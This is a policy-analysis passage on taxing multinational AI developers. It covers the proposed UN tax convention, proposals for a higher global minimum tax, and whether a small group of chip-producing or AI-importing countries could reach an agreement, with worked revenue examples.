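Developing countries have long complained that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, dominates international tax rules. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted 119 to 9 to negotiate its own tax convention. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the remaining countries are due to finish in 2027.

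The draft would tax multinationals where they do business instead of where they report their profits, according to Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026). The campaign group estimates that this would raise $394 billion a year, far more than the $280 billion or so a year that it said in 2025 governments lose to profit shifting. It also estimates that Microsoft alone would pay at least €2.5 billion more in the European Union. The European Union and Britain still opposed the text in November 2026.

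An importing country's gain would depend on how the convention defines doing business. In the earlier example, dividing profit among countries in proportion to sales let Germany tax $1.5 billion of a developer's $30 billion. Suppose the developer is American and has 5 percent of its sales but only 1 percent of its staff in Germany. Germany can tax $900 million if sales and staff count equally, but only $300 million if staff alone count, in which case most of the profit stays in the United States.

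Some countries also want the convention to require members to renegotiate their tax treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. This could matter a great deal for AI, because those treaties often stop countries from withholding tax on licence fees. But if the United States stayed outside the convention, it would not have to renegotiate, so its treaty with Germany would remain in force.

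### A higher minimum for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust wants to build on the existing agreements instead of replacing them. It would gradually raise the minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals, perhaps to 25 percent, while each country kept its own rates for smaller companies. Pillar One, the stalled plan for dividing profit among countries according to sales, would let customers' countries tax a quarter of very high profits. The Trust would raise that share to as much as half.

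In the earlier Pillar One example, doubling that share would raise Germany's revenue from $75 million to $150 million. Contrary to the Windfall Trust's claim, this change would also affect the total tax that companies pay, unless all countries had the same rate. Moving $1 billion of taxable profit from Ireland at 15 percent to Germany at 30 percent would raise the total by $150 million.

It roughly estimates that a 25 percent minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year. It acknowledges that tax experts will doubt that governments could ever agree on this, but argues that an AI-driven economic crisis might change what is politically possible. A crisis might do that, but it could also make governments more protective of the companies they have.

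A higher minimum also increases the reward for staying out. With a 15 percent minimum, a company that pays the US rate of 12.6 percent on its foreign profits saves at most 2.4 points compared with a foreign rival. With a 25 percent minimum, it would save 12.4 points, or $1.24 billion on $10 billion of profit. Local minimum taxes could remove much of this advantage, but every country where American companies book profits would have to raise its rate.

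### Does AI make agreement easier?

An agreement on AI would need only a few countries. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. Five or six governments can negotiate and check that the others are keeping their promises more easily than 147 can.

These countries could also punish governments that undercut them, for example by refusing to sell chips to a Gulf state that offered data centres a tax rate of zero. The threat would do little against a haven that only holds the rights to models, such as the Cayman Islands, because companies can book licence income there without chips.

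Agreement is difficult because the countries whose consent matters most also have the most to lose. Suppose half of an American developer's $30 billion profit comes from foreign customers. The United States taxes that half at about 14 percent and collects $2.1 billion. If countries instead allocated all taxable profit according to where sales were made, the United States would lose that revenue. Less is at stake today because Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet pay federal corporate income tax, but the loss would grow with their profits.

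More tax revenue may not persuade governments that see AI as a matter of national security to cooperate. In the table of countries A and B, a country that is undercut loses only money. But if the United States thought that higher taxes would help Chinese developers catch up, it might refuse even a deal that raised its revenue. A tax on rents alone should not slow investment much, but a government would have to trust that the tax reached only rents and that its rival was charging it too.

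AI probably makes a worldwide agreement harder, but an agreement among countries that import AI is more realistic. The European Union wrote the minimum tax into law for its members, and 26 of the 33 countries and territories that apply the backup rule are in Europe. A similar group could introduce the same modest levy on AI use, so call centres and other business customers could not avoid it by moving within the group. American tariffs against the whole group would also cost the United States more than tariffs against one member. But the other G7 countries gave way together in 2025 when Congress threatened their investors, so even a large group might not secure more than a small share of the developers' profits.
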